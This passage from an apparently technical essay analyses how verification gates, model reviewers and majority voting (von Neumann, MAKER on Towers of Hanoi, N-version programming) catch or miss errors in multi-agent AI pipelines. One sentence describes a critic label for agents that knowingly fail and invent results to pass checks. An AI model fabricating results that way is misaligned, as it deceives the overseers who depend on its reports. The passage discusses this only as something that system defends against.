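Suppose agents hand over 10,000 pieces of work, and 5% are faulty. The gate catches 80% of the faulty pieces, so its escape rate, the share of faulty pieces it misses, is 20%. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces.

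| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Rejected | 400 | 475 | 875 |

About 1.1% of the accepted work is still faulty, down from 5%. But 54% of the rejected pieces had nothing wrong with them. There are 19 times as many sound pieces as faulty ones, so even a small share of them outnumbers the faults. In general, if a share p of the work is faulty, the escape rate is x and the false-alarm rate is q:

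faulty share of accepted work = px / (px + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If the agents redo every rejected piece and submit it to the same gate, they need about 1.10 attempts per accepted piece (1 / 0.9125). Rework therefore adds almost 10% to their workload, and more than half of it is on pieces that were fine. It can also introduce faults. If agents break sound work as often as Cuadron and Gupta's did after false alarms (1.4–11.4% of rounds), the 475 false alarms here would lead to between 7 and 54 new faults, although the gate would check those pieces again.

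Better agents make fewer faults, but then a larger share of the rejections is unjustified:

| Faulty before the gate | Faulty among accepted | Sound among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 86% |

A second gate with the same rates would cut the 100 remaining faults to 20, if its misses are independent of the first gate's, but it would also reject another 451 sound pieces.

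### How a false figure becomes hard to check

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces false figures through a pipeline similar to the one in the copper example. The four roles are the same, but the researcher takes its figures from company filings, and each later agent sees only the previous agent's text. The reviewer can therefore check whether the report is consistent, but not whether its figures are right.

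Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. To find the false figures in each agent's output, they had a GPT-4o judge without access to the filings flag claims that looked suspicious, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct values.

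| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparison | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper illustrates the decline with Boeing. The researcher gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion. From this the analyst calculates an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the rising costs to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer praises the reasoning. Anyone with the filing can check the original figure in seconds. Checking the increase takes the figures for both years and the calculation, and if a later draft says only that costs rose, it contains no number to compare. (The false Boeing figure is about 13% too high, so it is subtler than the ones in the experiment.)

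A stronger judge catches more errors but still misses some. On the researcher's output, where the figures are easiest to check, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Without the filing, a judge can only assess whether a number is plausible, and many false dollar amounts are plausible. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for the judges, so a model with a higher score may simply flag more output, whether or not it is wrong.

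### What the gates achieved

In another experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, Singh and Pawar compared a pipeline without checks, one with a check after the reviewer, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs. Both kinds of check compared numbers with reference values. The gates also added a note giving the next agent the correct figure.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Gates at handoffs |
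|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of them | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a false alarm. The drop in quality came mainly from incomplete repairs. In about a third of the interventions, the next agent removed the false figure without inserting the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The quality score also did not account for accuracy, because the model that assigned it had no access to the filings.

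### Whether early checks are better

Singh and Pawar conclude from these results that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison was uneven because no agent could act on what the end check found. The check therefore could not reduce survival, and the 2.3-point difference is presumably due to chance. In the experiment without gates, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the false figures in the reviewer's output. An end check that sent faulty reports back might have removed many of them, though the analyst and writer would have had to redo their parts.

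The design also favoured the gate between the researcher and the analyst, because every false figure entered the pipeline just before it. That gate can't catch mistakes the analyst or the writer makes later. All the gates could also compare figures with the correct values. An operator who already had those values for every figure would hardly need a researcher agent.

Singh and Pawar report escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% at the three gates, and they interpret the last one as a sign that prose hides errors almost completely. However, they seem to have divided each gate's catches by all 346 false figures, including those that had already disappeared from the text. Their counts of the figures still present allow a rough correction:

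| Gate before | Published escape rate | False figures still present | Escape rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | about 22% |
| Writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | about 26% |
| Reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | about 57% |

The gate before the reviewer is still much the weakest, so the explanation probably holds, but in a milder form.

The same problem affects the decline in detection. Without checks, only 65.9% of the false figures remained in the writer's output, close to the 65.0% that the comparison program found at that stage. The two experiments used different models, so this is only suggestive, but much of the apparent loss of detectability may come from figures that dropped out of the text. However, a figure seems to count as present only if the altered number itself appears. If the writer omits the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% increase, the error counts as gone even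 though it has only become harder to find.

Multiplying the published escape rates gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6% for false figures, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to differences in how agents write numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B". A bigger problem is that the multiplication assumes the gates catch errors independently. The gate before the analyst caught 75.4% of the false figures by itself, and all three gates together caught only 76.9%. The other 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the share the formula predicts, and some of these must have dropped out of the text later.

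The two later gates may still have been useful as reminders. The analyst's output contained 70.2% of the false figures even though the gate before it had flagged 75.4%, so the analyst evidently often failed to act on the warning. After another gate, the share fell to 24.6%. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with only the earliest gate, which would show whether the repeated warnings helped.

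They also tested only a straight chain of fairly weak models. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows, many of which branch. Faults in the final step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Faults in between did the least, because later agents often corrected them. Steps that combine many inputs were also especially vulnerable. With a limited budget, Ro and colleagues would therefore check the final step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs.

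These models were small too (mostly around 8 billion parameters), but the result makes sense because an early gate stops errors before other agents build on them, and a final gate is the only one that can catch the last agent's mistakes.

### Tests and comparisons with sources

Compilers and tests take little compute to run and usually show where the fault is, but they only cover what somebody has thought to check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

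A failing test doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for one project and found 15 errors that Claude corrected before committing. Four were in the code, eight were in the tests, and three arose because Claude had changed the code correctly but not updated the tests. Fifteen errors are too few to estimate precise rates, but an agent that changed the code after every failed test would have damaged correct code.

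Comparing claims with a source works well for facts and figures, with only one false alarm in 266 interventions. But it requires a source and a claim that still resembles what the source contains.

### What model reviewers miss

A model reviewer can look for any kind of error, but its accuracy varies with the material. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 historical code changes from public projects, each with a known bug. In its five most important comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

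Reviewers did much better when the changed lines alone revealed the bug. That was true of 46% of the bugs in public projects but only 23% in two large company codebases, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Across six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

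These percentages don't show how the agents would perform as gates. Every change in the test contained a bug, so Yang, He and colleagues could not measure how often a reviewer rejects sound work. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a gate that rejected every change with a comment might accept almost nothing.

Agents reviewing code for security flaws can also notice a problem without understanding it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real vulnerabilities. The models each found between 32.5% and 78.1%, and all eight missed the same 23. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program had already freed. All eight models reported something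 in that file, but several described a memory leak or a logic error. Such a report might stop the change, but it would send a repair agent after the wrong fault. The models found about 70% of flaws in one file and fewer than 40% of those that spanned five or more.

Some results are much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems detected only about a third of known defects, and concludes that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what to merge. The test used older models without tools to explore the code, which probably explains much of the difference. It also found that Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, detected only 8.1% of the known defects even though 78% of its comments were useful, so useful comments are poor evidence that a gate works.

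Scores also depend on who decides what counts as a problem. In the *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The lowest figures come from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which covers the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. OpenCode caught 3.9% of the issues people had flagged in these files, and Claude caught 3.2%. In one case, OpenCode praised the folder structure in a file that mentioned a nonexistent directory. Some of the issues people flagged may have been matters of taste, so these percentages probably understate the share of real errors the agents caught. Still, a weak check is a poor choice for these files because many agents may follow the same one.

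### Escapes and false alarms together

Shen and colleagues measured how often reviewers accept wrong work and reject correct work. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Opus, one of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any combination of model and effort. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of wrong patches and rejected about 9% of correct ones.

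By the stronger tests, 16.7% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. A gate with the average rates above would lower that share only to about 11.4%, and half of its rejections would be false alarms. Real performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found nearly the opposite pattern on short programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted at most 7% of faulty programs but rejected 26% to 62% of correct ones. Asking for more careful reviews mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. On one set of programs, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty ones when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain itself. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more false alarms for each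 additional faulty program caught.

The models in that study are old and could not run the code. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could run it, and were allowed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. The patches they reviewed were also harder to judge, because the usual tests had already removed the obvious failures. An escape rate measured on ordinary errors is therefore too low for a reviewer whose input has already passed another check.

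### When a gate holds up the work

In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, a review by Opus 5 took 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Reviewing every commit in a swarm that makes 1,000 an hour would therefore require about 163 reviews running at once and cost almost $3,000 an hour. Running the reviews in parallel would avoid the queue that led Cursor to remove its integrator, but reviewers would still be judging outdated code, because about 163 more commits would arrive before each review finished.

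A review can take much longer and still find about the same share of flaws. Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the security flaws, taking 1.4 minutes and costing $0.44 per change, while GLM 5.3 found 74.7%, taking 20.8 minutes and costing $4.99 per change.

For the small models in *Sherlock*, a single check took up to 28.9 times as long as the step it covered, or cost up to 53.2 times as much. Ro and colleagues therefore let the next agents start while the check runs. If the check changes the output substantially, the system discards any work based on the original output and restarts the agents from the corrected version. Most checks left a large share of outputs unchanged, so waiting would often have gained nothing. The method cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22–49%, depending on the benchmark.

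If a check confirms 80% of outputs, the agents waste the work they did during the check one time in five. In the balance model, an error stays open only until the check finishes, and the rollback removes its secondary errors. This works only if the system can undo what the agents did. It can delete a draft, but it can't take back a payment or an email to a customer.

### Which errors can wait

An error can wait for a late check if it stays about as easy to find as it was at the start. Compiler errors and failing tests usually do, and so does a false figure that appears in the finished report next to its source. In the experiment without gates, at least one of Singh and Pawar's two methods found 244 of the 346 false figures at every stage, so even a chain that passes on only text leaves most errors of this kind visible. A single check at the end can cover every agent's work for such errors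 without delaying any handoff, as long as the checker has the authority and time to send work back.

If later work would hide an error, it needs to be caught before the next agent uses the output. For example, a wrong price is hidden once the analyst passes on only the trend. A misread instruction is also hard to detect later, because everything the agents build on it can be consistent and pass tests that share the misreading. Errors that lead to an irreversible action need the same early check, even if they are easy to see.

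The format of the handoff can move an error from one group to the other. If the analyst passes on the 8.3% increase with both years' costs, the page of the filing and the formula, a program can recompute it at any later point. Singh and Pawar mention such structured handoffs as an alternative to gates but did not test them. An operator could test them by planting the same false figures in both versions of a pipeline and counting how many the final check finds in each.

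## Voting among repeated attempts

A gate needs a source, a test or a good reviewer to recognise a wrong result. Without any of these, a pipeline can have several agents attempt the same step separately and accept the most common answer. If each attempt is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three attempts will be right 97.2% of the time.

### A vote among unreliable parts

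The theory is much older than AI agents. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, asked how a machine can compute reliably when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that count votes. His basic voting part takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the majority. With probability e it fails and outputs the opposite. (Here e is the failure rate of the voting part, not of an agent's step.)

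Suppose each input is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3h²(1 − h) + h³, or 3h² − 2h³. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the part works, or if most inputs are right and the part fails. Together these give:

new error rate = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

If three separate copies of the machine each produce such an output, another voting part can take the three outputs as its inputs, and the formula applies again with the new error rate as h. If e is 1% and the initial error rate is 20%, successive rounds of voting reduce the rate to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.07%, and it settles at about 1.03%. If e is 20% instead, the rate rises to 26%, 30% and 33% and approaches 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

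The rate settles where a round of voting leaves h unchanged:

h = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 6e) / (1 − 2e)))

This has a solution below one half only if e is less than 1/6.

| Failure rate of the voting part | Error rate after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1003% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

This is the classic argument that an error rate can stay low indefinitely even though the parts keep failing. As in the balance model, each round adds some new errors and removes most of the old ones. But the rate can never fall below e, because the last part can fail even when everything before it worked.

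Voting doesn't perform the computation itself, so between votes the machine has to combine signals that carry different information. An error in any of them can spoil the result. If a component fails with probability e and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability h, the error rate can rise to e + 3h. Von Neumann proved that one round of voting per operation keeps the rate low if e is below 0.73%. At e = 0.41%, for example, it can hold the error rate at each output to 2%. More rounds raise the limit on e, but not beyond 1/6.

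### What the redundancy costs

Every vote in this design needs three copies of everything that came before it, so a calculation with 160 successive operations needs about 3^160 parts, or 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann estimated that this is somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

His second design needs fewer components. It sends each signal over a bundle of N lines and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of them are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage mixes the lines at random and compares them in small groups, which brings the bundle back towards agreement. The lines are mixed because a part that keeps receiving its own output can preserve a mistake forever.

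With e = 0.5%, the chance that an operation fails drops from 2.7% with 1,000 lines to about one in six billion with 10,000. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 lines per signal to run for eight hours between errors. Using 17,500 lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He concluded that the method was impractical with the technology of the time.

Adding a modest number of lines to a bundle makes failures much rarer, so the bundles need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, writes that von Neumann's circuits replace n reliable components with a number of unreliable ones that grows no faster than n log n.

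Engineers adopted a much simpler version. In 1962, Lyons analysed triple-modular redundancy, in which three identical modules feed one voting circuit, and allowed for failures of that circuit. A module could be anything from a single logic gate to a complete computer. For AI agents, the equivalent choice is how much work to do between votes, and it greatly affects the cost.

### How MAKER votes

MAKER, the system with which Meyerson and colleagues completed more than a million steps, votes after every step. Its agents are minimal: each answers a single prompt and stops. For each step, the harness does the following:

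1. It gives several agents the same step, with the overall plan, the current state of the task and the action taken in the previous step, but no other record of earlier work.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It compares the remaining answers and asks for more until one of them leads every other by k votes.
4. It passes the winning answer to the next step as the new state.

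Agents see so little of the earlier work that they have no history of mistakes to imitate, which avoids the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. But they also can't notice when the state they receive is wrong. MAKER doesn't correct errors after a vote, so one wrong decision spoils the result.

To find the chance that a vote goes right, suppose each answer is right with probability p and otherwise is always the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, since different wrong answers would split their votes. Take a sequence in which the right answer wins by three, such as right, wrong, right, right, right. If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins by three instead. The original sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the swapped one. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it must also be the odds that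 the right answer wins. For a lead of k votes:

P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

As in the chain formula, the chance of no error in s steps is this probability raised to the power s. With p = 99% and a million steps:

| Required lead, k | Odds of a right decision | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 2.04 | practically 0 |
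| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 4.08 | 99% |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion to 1 | 5.10 | 99.99% |

The rule is also more efficient than a fixed majority. With p = 99%, a majority of three is wrong in 0.030% of decisions, while a required lead of two is wrong in only 0.010%. The lead of two usually needs only two answers, because more are needed only when those two disagree.

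### Why k grows so slowly

The table below shows the lead, k, required for a 90% chance of no errors. Each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds of choosing the correct answer at a step by 99, so the agents can complete a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

| Chance that one answer is right | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Average votes per step, for 1 million steps |
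|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 23 | 40 | 57 | 200 |

The number of votes needed per step depends heavily on the agent's accuracy and very little on the number of steps. An agent that is right 60% of the time can still work in theory, but it needs 50 times as many votes as one that is right 99% of the time.

These numbers are much smaller than von Neumann's. His computer performed about 1.4 × 10^13 operations in eight hours. For that many operations, at the same 0.5% error rate per attempt, MAKER's formula gives a required lead of six votes, and a majority vote among 15 attempts would also be enough. Von Neumann needed 14,000 lines mainly because his voting parts failed as often as the rest. MAKER's harness is ordinary software that compares and counts answers, so e is practically zero.

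Voting after every step also keeps the cost down. If each agent carried out 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step before a vote, it would get all of them right only once in about 23,000 attempts, so the harness would wait a very long time for two correct answers that agree. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-step task with a 90% chance of success costs about twice as much when each agent carries out 100 steps as when each carries out one, and more than 10,000 times as much when each carries out 1,000.

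### A million moves without an error

The test was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Single models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which require 31 and 63 moves.

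Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got a single move wrong. The rate stayed about the same as they added disks, which supports the assumption of a constant error rate, at least when every agent starts with a short, clean prompt. They then used these rates to estimate what each model would cost for the full task. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest overall. Even a perfect model has to produce a million answers, so an expensive one can't make up its price through accuracy. The choice of GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. (An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable.)

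About one in a thousand ordinary answers from GPT-4.1 mini was wrong. To have a 95% chance of finishing without an error, MAKER needed a lead of three votes, which means at least 3.1 million answers in total. At exactly one error per thousand, the formula predicts a 35% chance of success with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. MAKER completed all the moves correctly. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes would have produced the same result.

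This result comes from one run by the people who built the system. It agrees with the formula, but one success isn't enough to distinguish a 99.9% chance of success from, say, an 80% chance.

### The hardest steps

Most steps ended after three votes, and the number still undecided shrank exponentially with each further round. But a few steps were much harder, and step 10,241 took 18 votes. At that step, one peg held a stack with disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom. The right answer was to move disk 2, but the wrong answers were to move disk 13 onto that stack, as if disk 14 were on top.

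The sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published show that some luck was involved. Two competing wrong answers made the same illegal move but listed the resulting stack differently, one with disk 13 at the beginning and the other with it at the end. The harness compared the move together with the new state, so it counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes. The right answer's lead kept growing in further samples, so it might have won anyway, but the vote would have been closer.

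Even one such step can greatly lower a run's chance of success. If the right answer appears 60% of the time at a step and a single wrong answer appears the other 40%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one 77% of the time. One such step lowers the whole run's chance of success from 99.9% to 77%, and three lower it to 46%. These steps are also hard to find in advance. Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on about 10,000 random steps. If a million steps included ten bad ones, a sample of that size would have only a 9% chance of including any of them.

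A test for repeated mistakes ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. But at one error per thousand steps, each run contains only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of the errors tended to recur, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no overlap.

### Why MAKER discards malformed answers

Many harnesses try to repair badly formatted answers, for instance by adding a missing bracket. Meyerson and colleagues did this at first, but found that bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. Long answers were another sign, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. At step 539,011, an agent concluded that it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1, found that this gave it three legal moves instead of one, and reasoned in circles until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

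For the full run, the harness limited answers to 750 tokens and rejected anything malformed. This barely changed the average error rate, since long answers were rare. It mainly reduced the number of steps where the first two answers were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have had no more than one or two such steps. Without strict filtering there were many more, especially when the harness repaired malformed answers.

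Discarding an answer wastes little work when the answer covers a single step. If the harness rejects one answer in ten, it needs 11% more attempts. Discarding the result of an hour of an agent's work would waste much more.

However, the filter also checked more than the format: it rejected any state in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. This check relies on knowledge of the task, and other tasks may not have one as simple and reliable.

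### What the result depends on

Every agent's prompt contained the complete strategy, which was to move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed direction if the last move did not involve disk 1, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by the company whose lab led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and generating ideas as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long task, so the result is not evidence that voting can find a good plan.

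The harness also needs to recognise when two answers are the same. In the copper example, it could compare prices from several researcher agents after converting them to the same unit and number of decimals. It could not compare the writer's paragraphs this way, because two good paragraphs almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But then the counting is no longer reliable, and von Neumann's limit applies again, so the pipeline can't be more accurate than the judge that makes the final decision.

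Finally, voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer appears 60% of the time and the right one 40%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to four lowers this to 16%.

The right answer can win without a majority, though. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calculates how often the most common of 16 answers is right when an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time, no answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The result is only 7.4% if the wrong answer is always the same, but 88.7% if the wrong answers are spread evenly over 32 possibilities. The paper also proves that treating different wrong answers as one can never help the right answer win. A judge that too readily treats answers as matching can therefore do harm, as could have happened at step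 10,241.

More attempts also don't help if an agent repeats its mistakes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote for individual people, a task that calls for judgement. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did.

### Votes on open-ended work

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond a fixed plan by having agents multiply large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on which proposal to use. The system then split the parts again, solved the smallest ones and voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Because agents voted on the proposals, the proposals didn't have to match. However, multiplication is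 an easy test of planning because each problem has exactly one right answer and the methods are well known.

Voting on a verdict also avoids the matching problem. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a system in which agents set up and run simulations of materials. Two GPT-5 critics read the full record of each subtask and choose one of four labels: pass, concern, reject or malicious. "Malicious" means that the agent knows it has failed and invents results to get past the checks. If the verdict calls for a revision, another model summarises the objections. This is a gate with two reviewers, so it has an escape rate and a false-alarm rate. MAKER's formula doesn't apply because the system never compares separate attempts at the same subtask.

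The voting rule for such a group can itself cause failures. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system that searches for proofs of open mathematical problems and accepts a proof only if critics running on several models all agree. The system also treated technical errors as rejections, so a single failed call could block a sound proof. If each of five critics had a 5% chance of failing or wrongly rejecting a sound proof, only 77% of sound proofs would pass. The system kept the critics' objections as guidance for later attempts, so a mistaken objection could also mislead agents that had made no mistakes.

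Even when a vote can't settle a question, disagreement can show which cases people need to review. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the step that caused each of 1,496 failed agent runs. The models agreed unanimously on 766 runs and by two to one on another 346, and people reviewed the other 384. The vote saved most of the manual work, but agreement doesn't prove that the models found the right step. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), some models answered multiple-choice questions with the choices in eight different orders. Even when a model gave the same answer every time, it was right in only 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

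Agents can also discuss their answers before they vote, but the mathematics above doesn't cover that. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a theory based on error-correcting codes, though it notes that MAKER resembles these codes in structure and not in mechanism. The paper excludes debates between agents, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong. Operators who want to rely on the voting formula should collect the answers before the agents see one another's work.

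### Preventing errors or repairing them

MAKER aims for no errors at all, whereas some coding swarms let agents make mistakes and repair them later. The better choice depends partly on how much work a repair takes. With a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of four votes takes about 308 additional attempts for each error prevented, and requiring a lead of two takes just over 100. Repair is more efficient if finding and fixing an error, along with any secondary errors, takes less work than those additional attempts. This is clearly the case for a missing bracket that the compiler reports within minutes.

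Voting makes more sense than later repair for errors that can't wait, such as a wrong payment. It also suits tasks like Towers of Hanoi, where each step depends on the exact result of the one before. But voting catches only mistakes that most attempts avoid, while later repair can use new information, such as a failed test or a user complaint.

A pipeline can combine voting with error tolerance. In the earlier illustration, agents made 1,000 changes an hour, of which 20 were faulty, and 50 errors were open in the steady state. If the agents could vote on each change and required a lead of two votes, faulty changes would fall to about 0.4 an hour and open errors to about one. More than a third of all snapshots would be free of errors, for slightly more than twice the work. Programmers can write the same change correctly in many ways, so agents can't usually vote on whole changes. But they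 could vote on decisions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a function should return seconds or milliseconds, before any agent writes code that depends on them.

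## Shared errors and planted errors

Votes and repeated checks work because agents rarely make the same mistake at the same time. When several agents tend to make the same errors on the same inputs, their errors are correlated, and extra agents can be almost useless. An attacker can also cause correlated errors.

### What misleading inputs do to a vote

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three agents are, which happens 0.9% of the time.

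Now suppose that 2% of the questions mislead all five agents. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so it errs on about 8.2% of the other questions. The majority is wrong on every misleading question and on about 0.5% of the rest, so it is wrong on about 2.5% of all questions.

| Agents that vote | Wrong majorities if errors are independent | Wrong majorities if 2% of questions mislead everyone |
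|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

Adding voters never brings the error rate below 2%. MAKER's rule of waiting until one answer leads by several votes doesn't help either, because on a misleading question the wrong answer gets that lead immediately. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since the measured error rate would be 10% in both cases.

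Gates can also share errors. Two gates that each miss 20% of faults let 4% through if their misses are independent. If both gates always miss the same 10% of faults, and their other misses are independent, about 11% get through, even though each gate still misses 20% overall.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this question long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently.

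In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

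The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The students had different backgrounds, and each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both universities.

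Voting still helped a lot. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of tests, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. But based on the individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of tests if their programs had failed independently.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. This account of their criticisms comes from Knight and Leveson's own rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

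Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote then fails too. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for quality, the programs in their own experiment failed far less often than those in the only earlier UCLA experiment for which individual failure rates had been published.

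The critics were right that the experiment used small programs written by students, but their own experiments did too. According to Knight and Leveson, a later NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991), which reported that experiment, was co-written by Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

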